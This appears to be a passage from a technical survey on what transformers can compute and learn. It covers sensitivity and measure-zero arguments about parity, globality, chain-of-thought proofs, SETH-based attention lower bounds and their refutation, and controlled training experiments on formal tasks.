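*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach that measures volume. It replaces average sensitivity with a sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have 1, and so on. For five bits, the profile is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 32) for PARITY, (0, 32, 0, 0, 0, 0) for FIRST and (12, 0, 0, 20, 0, 0) for MAJORITY.

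The transformers in this analysis have a fixed size, and their parameters lie in a bounded region. Their output must be at least ξ for "yes" and at most −ξ for "no", where ξ is the margin. The results depend on the stabilizing constant ε in layer normalization.

If ε is above zero, as in real software, each layer can magnify a difference by at most 1/√ε. Flipping one bit then changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Once n is large enough that this change is less than 2ξ, no flip can turn a "yes" into a "no", so the transformer can't compute any function that gives both answers. This holds for every parameter setting, so it is a limit on expressivity, and it applies to MAJORITY and FIRST as much as to PARITY. The bound is also very loose, since with ε = 0.00001 and six layers, the constant includes a factor of about 10³⁰.

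If ε is exactly zero, the magnification has no upper limit, and the hand-built PARITY transformer keeps its confidence at every length. For this case Kövér and colleagues draw the parameters at random:

1. A large magnification needs a vector very close to the line on which all entries are equal. Each layer adds a random bias vector, and the chance of landing within a small distance of that line shrinks as the distance to the power D − 1, where D is the length of the vector.
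2. Adding up these chances over positions and layers shows that, for any given long string, a random transformer almost certainly magnifies little on that string and on every string one flip away.
3. Each flip then changes the output by less than 2ξ, so the transformer's sensitivity at that string is 0.
4. The chances of an exception, added over all input lengths, have a finite sum. By a standard result in probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, exceptions then occur at only finitely many lengths, with probability 1.

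The theorem is that, with probability 1, a random transformer with L layers has at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large n. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so the parameters that compute either function at every length have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

### Does measure zero make a function unlearnable?

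The abstract concludes that any function without such strings is "provably unlearnable". But the theorem proves only that a random draw of parameters fails on long enough inputs, and it involves no training data, loss or learning algorithm. The paper never formally defines "learnable", though its introduction informally describes learnability as whether training can reach the right parameters.

Kövér and colleagues connect this to training through an analogy with Bayesian inference, in which no amount of evidence can give positive probability to a set that started with zero probability. They concede that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. In the paper's lay summary, they go further and write that "training cannot easily navigate there either", but the theorem does not show this.

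Suppose we fit a line y = ax + b to data from y = 2x + 1. The correct setting, a = 2 and b = 1, is a single point in the plane of possible settings, so it has measure zero and a random start will miss it. Gradient descent with a small enough step still converges to it from every start. After finitely many steps the parameters will usually not be exactly 2 and 1, but if learning required exact values, nobody could learn a straight line. Measure zero also means little on a computer, because a computer can store only finitely many parameter settings and any finite set has measure zero. The real difference between the line and PARITY is that parameters close to the right ones are good enough for the line but not for PARITY on long strings, which is the fragility that Hahn and Rofin prove.

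The theorem has no consequences for short inputs. At any single length, a network that exceeds the margin on all 2ⁿ strings stays correct after any small enough change to its parameters, so the solutions at that length have positive volume. The volume falls to zero only when the network must be correct at every length. The length at which a random transformer starts to fail depends on the parameters drawn, and the paper gives no bound on it. For D = 128 and L = 2, the theorem gives n^26.75 insensitive strings. At n = 100 this would be about 3 × 10⁵³, but there are only about 10³⁰ strings of that length, so the theorem does not apply at 100 bits. Most strings in the paper's experiments are that long. All the transformers trained on FIRST learned it perfectly, although FIRST is in the same category as PARITY under the theorem. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their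 results as asymptotic.

The proof also seems to establish more than the paper concludes. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameters that compute MAJORITY have positive volume, because MAJORITY has so many insensitive strings. But at each odd length, some strings are nearly balanced, such as 51 ones followed by 50 zeros, and a transformer that computes MAJORITY must change its answer when one of those ones flips. By steps 2 and 3 of the proof, the chance that a random transformer does so on one such string per length goes to zero as the length grows, provided that D − 1 > 4L. The parameters that compute MAJORITY at every length then have measure zero too, and the same argument works for any function that keeps giving both answers on long strings. Having measure zero therefore doesn't distinguish PARITY from MAJORITY, which the paper's transformers learned perfectly at 100 bits. The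 theorem is informative about the architecture and its random initialization, but average sensitivity better explains which functions training finds.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, measure a task's difficulty by its globality. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, carry a usable amount of information about the answer. "Usable" means at least an inverse power of the input length n, such as 1/n².

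The paper's main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n points. These edges form either one cycle of length 2n or two separate cycles of length n, and the model has to tell whether two marked points are connected. With n = 4 there are eight edges, and any three of them look the same in both cases. In general, any n − 1 edges carry no information about the answer, so the globality is at least n.

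Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent can efficiently train a standard transformer to do better than guessing if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove one direction for one task, a variant with either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. The proof assumes random initial parameters, gradients averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, and some noise or rounding. It covers transformers of any polynomial size, including ones deep enough to express the task. Unlike the statistical-query bounds on hidden parities, it concerns a single known task.

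The barrier comes from combining random initialization with an objective that scores only the final answer. A randomly initialized transformer is equally likely to favour any group of positions, and averaged gradients do not indicate which group to favour. Abbe and colleagues point out that position vectors marking the relevant bits would probably make some tasks of high globality learnable.

However, the conjecture does not explain the usual failures on PARITY, for which the sensitivity argument is more relevant. The parity of k hidden bits, with k at most n/2, has globality k. But the number of ones determines the parity of the whole string, so the globality of PARITY is as low as possible. The conjecture therefore implies that a transformer whose size may grow with the input can learn to do better than guessing on PARITY.

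A scratchpad, a written chain of intermediate steps, lowers globality if the training data contain the right steps. For a hidden parity, the scratchpad can list the running parity of the hidden bits. Each entry then depends on the previous entry and one input bit, so the globality falls from k to 2. For the cycle task, the scratchpad can list the points visited on a walk from the first marked point, which gives a globality of 3. Space for writing is not enough by itself, because Abbe and colleagues extend their impossibility proof to transformers that may write a scratchpad of polynomial length but get no training signal about its contents. The right scratchpad provably lowers globality, but only experiments support the direction of the conjecture in which training then succeeds.

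### Proofs that supervised steps make parity learnable

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that training succeeds for a simplified one-layer transformer. The task is to compute the parity of a hidden set of k out of d bits. Each bit is −1 or +1, and the parity is the product of the bits in the set. In the scratchpad, the model multiplies these bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. If the set contains bits 1, 4, 6 and 7, the three steps are x_1x_4, x_6x_7, and the product of these two.

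At each step, attention should give equal weight to the two right positions and none to the others. The average of their values a and b is then 1, −1 or 0. A fixed feed-forward function maps 1 and −1 to 1 and 0 to −1, which yields the product ab.

Training starts with equal attention to all earlier positions. The model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. For each step, the gradient contains averages of the form "correct result × value at position i × value at position j" over all the examples. If i and j are the right pair, this product is 1 in every example. Otherwise the positive and negative cases nearly cancel, leaving an average of around 0.003 for 100,000 examples. The gradient is therefore largest at the right two positions. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single update with a suitably large step size and slightly more than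 d² examples (up to a constant) learns any hidden parity, with an error that goes to zero as d grows.

They also prove a version without teacher forcing, in which the model builds on its own earlier steps. Training takes log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32, because each update fixes one level of the pairing. This version still compares every step with the correct one, and it needs a filter that blocks unreliable intermediate results and a rule that rounds the parameters to whole numbers. Whole-number settings form a set of measure zero, so this is also an example of training that ends in such a set.

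Kim and Suzuki show that, without supervised steps, gradient methods need many updates if the errors in the gradients can take the worst possible form. If the number of examples is exponential in d, the number of updates must be exponential too. The bound is much weaker for polynomially many examples. With d = 64 and 64¹⁵ (about 10²⁷) examples, it shows only that the method needs more than roughly 64 updates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

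The step labels help because they reveal the hidden subset in small pieces. There are only 2,016 pairs among 64 bits, so averages can easily identify the pair that determines the first step, whereas about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32 bits could determine the final answer. The same simplified transformer succeeds once it gets a signal for every step, so the obstacle is the objective and the labels in the data. However, the transformer's design already fixes much of the solution, since attention depends only on positions and the feed-forward function multiplies pairs.

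*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) similarly proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to solve PARITY over the whole string, step by step. It also shows that a transformer trained on even pairs, an easier task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match, can solve PARITY without further training if a program applies it repeatedly. This works because checking whether two symbols match is the same operation as updating a running parity.

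### How many examples the steps save

Supervised steps can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) distinguishes statistical hardness, where there are too few examples, from computational hardness, where the search is intractable. Kim and Suzuki's result is about computational hardness.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training examples are needed to learn a model that applies the same next-token function T times and gives the last token as its answer. Let d be the VC dimension of the class that contains this function. If the data include only the answers, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to T × d. If the data include every step, a number proportional to d × log T is enough, so doubling T adds only a fixed amount. For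 some classes with d = 100 and T = 1,000, any learner given fewer than 50,000 examples with only the answers will, for some target function, have an error of at least 25% with a probability of at least 80%.

Visible chains reduce the number of training examples needed because each chain shows the same function applied T times. If every step used a different function, the number needed would still grow in proportion to T. The theorem does not depend on the architecture. It assumes a learner that can find a function that fits all the data, and does not show that gradient descent finds one. Joshi and colleagues also show that if fitting single next tokens takes polynomial time, learning from visible chains does too, but learning from answers alone may take longer than polynomial time.

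*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much the steps reveal about a particular task. A function whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has some probability p of matching both the correct steps and the correct answer on a random input, so it matches all of m random examples with probability p^m. The chain-of-thought information, I, is the smallest value of −ln p among all such functions. If H is the class of candidate functions, the number of examples needed is proportional to ln|H| / I, compared with ln|H| / ε for answers alone.

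Suppose ln|H| is 20 and ε is 0.001. With answers alone, the formula gives 20,000 examples. If every bad function produces a wrong step or answer on at least half of all inputs, I is at least 0.69 and the formula gives about 29. For hidden parities on random strings, supervising the steps reduces the computation but, by the same formula, not the number of examples. A wrong subset that differs from the right one in a single bit gives a correct running tally and a correct answer whenever that bit is 0, which is half the time. A learner that sees only answers therefore catches the mistake as often as one that also sees the steps, and 25 examples are enough for 20 bits in either case.

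Researchers are still working out how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the chain, the subject of *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that learning from visible chains is at least as hard as learning to predict a single token. A central question in that paper is whether long chains are any harder.

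### Generalizing to longer inputs

None of these sample bounds covers a model that trains on short strings and has to handle longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a theory for this case in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. For each n, their idealized learner takes all transformers with room for n tokens, keeps those that are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the size of the parameters and the use of position-specific rules. Huang and colleagues prove that if one fixed, suitably simple computation solves the task at every length, then the learner's choice is correct up to length n for all large enough n.

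One way to show that such a computation exists is to write it in C-RASP, the small language based on counting earlier tokens. A short C-RASP program computes MAJORITY by counting the ones and zeros and comparing the totals, so the theory guarantees that the idealized learner generalizes on MAJORITY. C-RASP cannot express PARITY without a chain of thought, so Huang and colleagues predict that transformers will fail to generalize on PARITY without one. Counting is a natural basis for the theory, since Lin and Barcelo consider transformers whose attention only takes plain averages a good approximation of softmax transformers.

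The theory replaces gradient descent with a perfect search, so any failure it predicts must come from the architecture and the preference for simple solutions. Changing what counts as simple shows that the training data are sufficient. A learner that picks the smallest finite automaton consistent with its data needs only the seven strings of up to two bits, including the empty one, to learn PARITY at every length. No one-state automaton fits their labels, and the only two-state automaton that does is the one for PARITY. In general, if the correct automaton has s states, all strings of up to 2s − 2 symbols are enough. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues doesn't specify how long the training strings must be for generalization to begin.

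Supervised steps do not guarantee length generalization either. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers trained on the cycle task with walks of 6 steps failed on graphs of the same size that required 12 steps. Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, changes attention so that each new step can use only the question and the step before it. The model then has to learn one update rule, whatever the number of steps. With it, transformers trained on PARITY with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

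## Impossibility proofs that depend on unproved conjectures

A conditional result is a theorem of the form "if conjecture C is true, then nothing can do X". Its proof establishes the if-then statement, but the claim that nothing can do X is only as certain as C. A well-known example concerns the time needed to run attention.

The usual method of computing attention calculates a score for every pair of positions, which is n² scores for an input of n tokens, or 10 billion for 100,000 tokens. The input and output of attention contain only about n × d numbers, where d is the length of each query and key, so their size alone does not rule out a method that skips most of the scores. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that no method can take much less than n² steps if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

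### From logic formulas to attention

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to N variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of up to k statements, such as "x_1 is true" or "x_2 is false", to hold. Exhaustive search tries all 2^N assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some fixed c > 0. SETH is the stronger conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

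The proof shows that a fast attention algorithm would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT:

1. Split the variables into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) assignments to each half. Turn each assignment into a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies that clause and 1 otherwise. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when the dot product of their vectors is 0. Finding such a pair is called the Orthogonal Vectors problem.
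2. Convert the two lists into queries and keys so that a solving pair has a dot product of at least t and every other pair has at most t − 1. Multiply the keys by 2 ln n. After exponentiation, a solving pair counts at least n² times as much as any other pair, so even n other pairs together add only 1/n as much. One sum per query then reveals whether a solution exists. A further step deals with softmax, which divides by the total.

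Each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so an attention algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps for every k, which would contradict SETH. The result holds for exact attention and for approximations within a constant factor, provided d grows faster than log n.

Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found that the size of the entries in the queries, keys and values matters too. They let d grow in proportion to log n, divide each score by d, and allow an error that shrinks as a power of n. Let B be the largest absolute value of any entry.

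- If B grows more slowly than √(log n), their algorithm takes n^(1+o(1)) steps, which is almost linear. This needs no conjecture.
- If B grows in proportion to √(log n), and SETH is true, then for any fixed q > 0 no algorithm takes n^(2−q) steps once the constants of proportionality are large enough.

The threshold comes from the exponential in softmax. After division by d, no score exceeds B². If B² is small compared with log n, a low-degree polynomial approximates the exponential well, and an algorithm can compute the sums without computing each score. If B² is comparable to log n, then e^(B²) is a power of n, and a single key can outweigh all the others. For a million tokens, √(ln n) is about 3.7, but the theorem does not give the constants, so one cannot tell which side of the threshold a real model is on.

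These theorems limit how fast attention can run, but not what it can compute. The usual method produces the right output in about n² steps, and a faster method would produce the same output in fewer. But the theorems do imply a limit on what faster replacements for attention can compute. If Orthogonal Vectors really takes about n² steps, no architecture whose single pass takes far fewer can solve it at every length, whatever its parameters.

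### The refutation of ETH and SETH

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in

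2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent eventually falls below cN for every c > 0, so both hypotheses are false.

The theorem "if SETH is true, attention takes quadratic time" is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to believe that attention takes quadratic time. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) likewise concludes that the reductions behind other SETH-based bounds hold, but that SETH cannot serve as evidence of hardness.

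A fast algorithm for SAT is not known to imply a fast algorithm for attention. The reduction turns fast attention into fast SAT, and nobody has found a reduction in the other direction.

### What the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis still supports

The proof by Duman Keles and colleagues uses Orthogonal Vectors as an intermediate step, so it can start from the hardness of that problem instead of SAT. Under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0, when the vectors' dimension grows faster than log n. SETH implies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis could be true even if SETH is false, so the quadratic bound needs only the weaker assumption. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the hypothesis remains open and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to refute it.

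Alman and Song assume SETH and prove their lower bound through approximate nearest-neighbour search. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that a version of this search is as hard as Orthogonal Vectors, so the threshold at √(log n) should also hold if SETH is false but the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is true.

However, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis has lost much of its support. SETH was a major reason to believe it, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another conjecture that had supported a version for longer vectors. The main remaining evidence is that people have looked for a faster algorithm for decades without finding one. The same was true of 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, until Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved it in about n^1.9992 steps in October 2026.

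Chukhin proves one version without any conjecture, showing that AC0 circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. But AC0 circuits cannot even compute PARITY, so this is weak evidence about ordinary programs.

### Candidates to replace SETH

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. Many lower bounds that assumed ETH still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. The bound on attention does not follow from it, because an n^1.9 attention algorithm would solve k-SAT in 2^(0.95N) steps, which the hypothesis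 allows.

Brunner and colleagues also point to a stronger, still open conjecture that no algorithm takes 2^((1−ε)N) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses if clauses may have any length. This would still rule out attention algorithms that take n^(2−ε) steps times a polynomial in d, by the two-list construction above.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, uses a conjecture about a special family of formulas whose clauses get longer as N grows, while the new algorithms' guarantees cover only fixed clause lengths. If the conjecture is true, no deterministic algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors in n^(2−ε) steps for vectors whose length is a certain power of log n. Zhou applies this to problems such as edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. The paper's general theorem seems to cover attention too, because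 the reduction from Orthogonal Vectors to attention adds little to the size of the problem. But the conjecture dates from 2026, so few people have had time to try to disprove it.

In October, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) re-derived many classical lower bounds in geometry from the k-AP Hypothesis instead of 3SUM. The k-AP Hypothesis concerns the time needed to find k evenly spaced numbers in a set. Fischer's algorithm refuted it weeks later, in November.

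### Faster attention for short vectors

If d stays fixed as n grows, attention can be computed in less than quadratic time, and the proof needs no conjecture. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps, even when the entries are large. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) lowers this to about n^(2−2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. The new exponent is 1 for d = 2 or 3, 4/3 for d = 4 or 5, and 3/2 for d = 6 or 7.

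Language models use much longer vectors. With d = 128, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is 2 − 2/65, or about 1.97. For a million tokens, this reduces n² by a factor of about 1.5. The formula also leaves out factors that depend on d and log n, which may well cancel the gain.

| Vector length d | Entries | Steps | Conjecture needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | any size | n^(2−2/(k+1)) are enough | none | Huang and Chen |
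| grows with log n | smaller than √(log n) | n^(1+o(1)) are enough | none | Alman and Song |
| grows with log n | about √(log n) | about n² are necessary | SETH (false) | Alman and Song |
| grows faster than log n | large | about n² are necessary | Orthogonal Vectors (open) | Duman Keles and colleagues |
| grows, however slowly | large | about n² are necessary | Orthogonal Vectors (open) | Huang and Chen |

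### An algorithm that never gets to save time

The refutation of SETH has almost no practical effect on SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's parameters that the algorithm in the main text searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A faster version in an appendix does so on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to save any time.

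The running-time formula suggests that the OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms are impractical. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1 in place of the O, the exponent for N = 1,000 is about 1,050, which is worse than exhaustive search's 1,000. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) also describes the algorithms as unlikely to be practical.

The lower bounds for attention are also asymptotic. Even if SETH had been true, the bounds would have allowed an algorithm that takes n²/1,000 steps, or one that is fast up to a billion tokens and slow beyond that. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes all the scores but runs much faster because it moves less data in and out of memory.

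### TC0 and NC1

The claim that log-precision transformers cannot compose permutations of five objects at every length in a single pass depends on the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists the question as open as of August 2026. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still called it a major open problem to show that some explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of depth two. This is a weaker goal, because a proof that NC1 is larger than TC0 would achieve it for every fixed depth.

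Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are very weak. A circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires (connections between gates) to compute PARITY on n bits. For a million bits at depth 5, that is about 1.19 million wires, ignoring constants. Yet Eric Allender and Michal Koucký proved that a slightly better bound could settle the conjecture. It would be enough to show that evaluating logical formulas takes at least, say, n^1.01 wires at every fixed depth.

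One obstacle to proving that NC1 is larger than TC0 is that TC0 circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. Many proofs of circuit lower bounds find an easily checked property that most functions have but that no function with small circuits has. For TC0, checking for such a property would be an efficient way to tell the pseudorandom functions from random ones. If these functions are secure, the proof can't use such a property.

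If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, the argument that transformers cannot compose permutation sequences of every length would fail, just as the SETH-based bounds on attention would fail if someone refuted SETH. Transformers might still be unable to compose permutation sequences of every length.

### Cryptographic assumptions

Kearns and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all small threshold circuits, assuming that breaking RSA, factoring or recognizing squares in modular arithmetic is hard. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum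 computers. The Financial Times reported that RSA with 2,048-bit keys is not broken, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026).

That report does not settle whether the theorem's assumption holds. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks RSA as the keys grow. An attack whose running time grew as the 20th power of the key length would refute it, but would take around 10^66 steps on a 2,048-bit key. Another attack could break 2,048-bit keys in practice without refuting the assumption, if its running time grew faster than any polynomial in the key length.

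Nobody has publicly refuted any of the three assumptions, but until the companies publish details, there is less reason to rely on them than before. Hardness of learning doesn't depend on these assumptions alone, because Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved related results in 2006 by assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Most of the newer US standards also rely on problems of this kind. The quantum attack that CIRG assessed suggests that some lattice assumptions may weaken too.

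### A conjecture that turned out to be true

Proving a conjecture removes the condition from every theorem that assumed it. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many results on approximation had assumed. One concerns dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Theorists had proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard if the conjecture is true, so that result now holds unconditionally.

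## Controlled training experiments

The proofs so far describe idealized transformers, idealized learners or both. In controlled experiments, researchers train real networks, keeping the architecture fixed and changing one part of the training, such as the examples, the order of the tokens or the outputs that the training signal covers. If networks that failed at a task succeed after such a change, the failure was not due to a limit of the architecture.

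### Seven theories and 19 tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with what transformers actually learn. Earlier sections introduced AC0, TC0, C-RASP and average sensitivity. The other three are:

- Star-free languages, the sets of strings that hard-attention transformers can recognize if each position sees only earlier ones. They can depend on the order of symbols, but not on counting in cycles, as PARITY does.
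- MPC (massively parallel computation), which treats positions as machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. Each machine may compute anything between rounds.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), which lets only a fixed number of bits and tokens pass from the first part of an input to the rest.

Of the seven theories, only sensitivity concerns learnability. The 19 tasks include PARITY, MAJORITY, looking up the symbol at a given position, functions of a few hidden bits, binary addition, bracket matching and questions about graphs. The team determined whether each task is easy or hard under each theory, and proved new results where no published result settled the question.

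The main experiment used one design, a transformer with 4 layers, 4 heads and vectors of 256 numbers. For each version of a task, the team trained it at six input sizes from 8 to 256, with five training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples and five random seeds, which makes 150 runs. Every run had 2,048 updates. If a is a network's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer, its score is

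(a − b) / (1 − b)

A task counts as solved at a given size if at least one run scores 90%. For a yes-or-no question with b = 50%, a 90% score requires 95% accuracy. A task is easy if the networks solve it at the largest size.

A second experiment trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them at sizes up to 256. A third tested five pretrained language models on the tasks, without step-by-step reasoning, at sizes up to 128. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were right. Its last row is a simple rule, included for comparison.

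| Theory | Small transformers, 19 tasks | Longer inputs, 16 tasks | Language models, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Only C-RASP and the star-free theory do much better than the simple rule in the first experiment, and no theory beats that rule on language models. Most errors are tasks that a theory classifies as easy but that the networks did not learn. Under TC0, for example, 17 of the 19 tasks are easy, and the small transformers learned eight of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem about TC0, which is only an upper bound. Altabaa and colleagues test a stronger, unproved claim when they count a TC0 task as "easy".

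C-RASP's errors are more informative. Small transformers at every size learned to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy the symbol after it, although C-RASP cannot express this task. C-RASP only counts tokens, whereas real attention can retrieve a token by its content. The team proves that, for a family of lookup tasks with a parameter m, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m (about 52,000 at m = 20), while a single softmax head needs vectors whose length grows only in proportion to m.

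The grades also depend on the amount of training. For binary addition, accuracy at the larger sizes was still rising with more training data and varied widely between seeds, so longer training might move some tasks out of the "hard" column.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Four of the theories correctly predicted that the networks would fail at PARITY. Three of them, AC0, C-RASP and the star-free theory, describe idealized transformers that can't compute PARITY for all input lengths. But the networks failed even at 8 bits, where a lookup table is enough to compute it.

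When trained on 65,536 8-bit examples, the five networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those examples right, although each possible string appeared about 2,000 times during training. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause.

Sensitivity does not fully explain the result either. Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to long inputs, and in their experiments some runs learned PARITY at up to 30 bits. The failure at 8 bits is probably due in part to this training recipe, which used one constant learning rate and a few thousand updates.

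The opposite error occurs with MAJORITY. The three theories built on hard attention predict that it is hard, because hard attention can't average over many positions, but the small transformers learned it at every size.

A theory can also correctly predict a failure but explain it wrongly, as happened when networks were trained to tell whether a graph contains a given edge. The input lists n edges between n points and then names the edge to look for. C-RASP and the star-free theory predicted that the networks would fail, because neither can express looking up content in a growing list, and the networks did fail. The team then also trained the networks to indicate, at each edge in the list, whether it was the one to look for. With this extra signal, the same architecture solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. In the second experiment, one network trained on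 graphs of up to 32 points still succeeded at 256. Transformers can therefore do the lookup, so the original failure was not due to the limit that the two theories had identified.

However, the denser version also moves the question to the front, because an edge can't be compared with a question that comes later in the text. The extra signal may therefore explain less of the improvement than it seems to, since moving the question was enough to turn failure into success in other graph experiments described below.

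### Sparse parity

All seven theories class the parity of two hidden bits as easy. The small transformers solved it even at 256 bits, but from 64 bits upwards, at most one of the 25 runs at each size succeeded. The failed runs almost certainly had enough data to identify the pair, since there are only 32,640 possible pairs among 256 bits and even the smallest training set had 256 examples. A task counts as solved if one run succeeds, so "easy" here means only that training can find a solution, even if most runs fail.

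The networks failed at larger sizes when the input named the two positions, so that they changed from one example to the next, but learned to look up a single named position without trouble. Learning to combine two lookups with a parity was evidently much harder than learning either part.

The success on hidden bits also bears on the theorem of Kövér and colleagues about functions whose parameters have measure zero. Flipping either hidden bit always changes the answer, so no string has sensitivity 0, which makes the function "provably unlearnable" in their paper's terms. Some runs still learned it, and in the second experiment, networks trained on up to 32 bits could still compute it at 256. The theorem concerns correctness at every length, so these results don't refute it, but they confirm that "unlearnable" in this sense poorly predicts what training finds at realistic lengths.

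### How a network represents positions

A transformer that adds a separate vector for each position uses an absolute encoding. Relative encodings make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Some models have no positional encoding and can infer order only because tokens can't attend to later ones.

Altabaa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with each of nine positional encodings and found that no encoding worked for every task. Absolute encodings based on sine waves generalized to longer inputs when the task was to look up one of the first 20 positions. Relative encodings worked for copying the symbol after an earlier occurrence, where 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding succeeded. For matching brackets of one type with no limit on nesting, only a network without an encoding succeeded, and only with one seed in five.

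A team that had tried only one encoding would have reported failures of length generalization on several of these tasks. A failure found with a single encoding is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

### Language models on the same tasks

The five language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, they reliably solved only two kinds of task: telling whether a string is all ones (or contains a one) and whether a graph contains an edge. The small transformers had failed at the graph task without extra supervision, but learned other tasks that the language models could not do. Neither success nor failure by a small network trained on one task is therefore a good guide to whether a language model can do that task.

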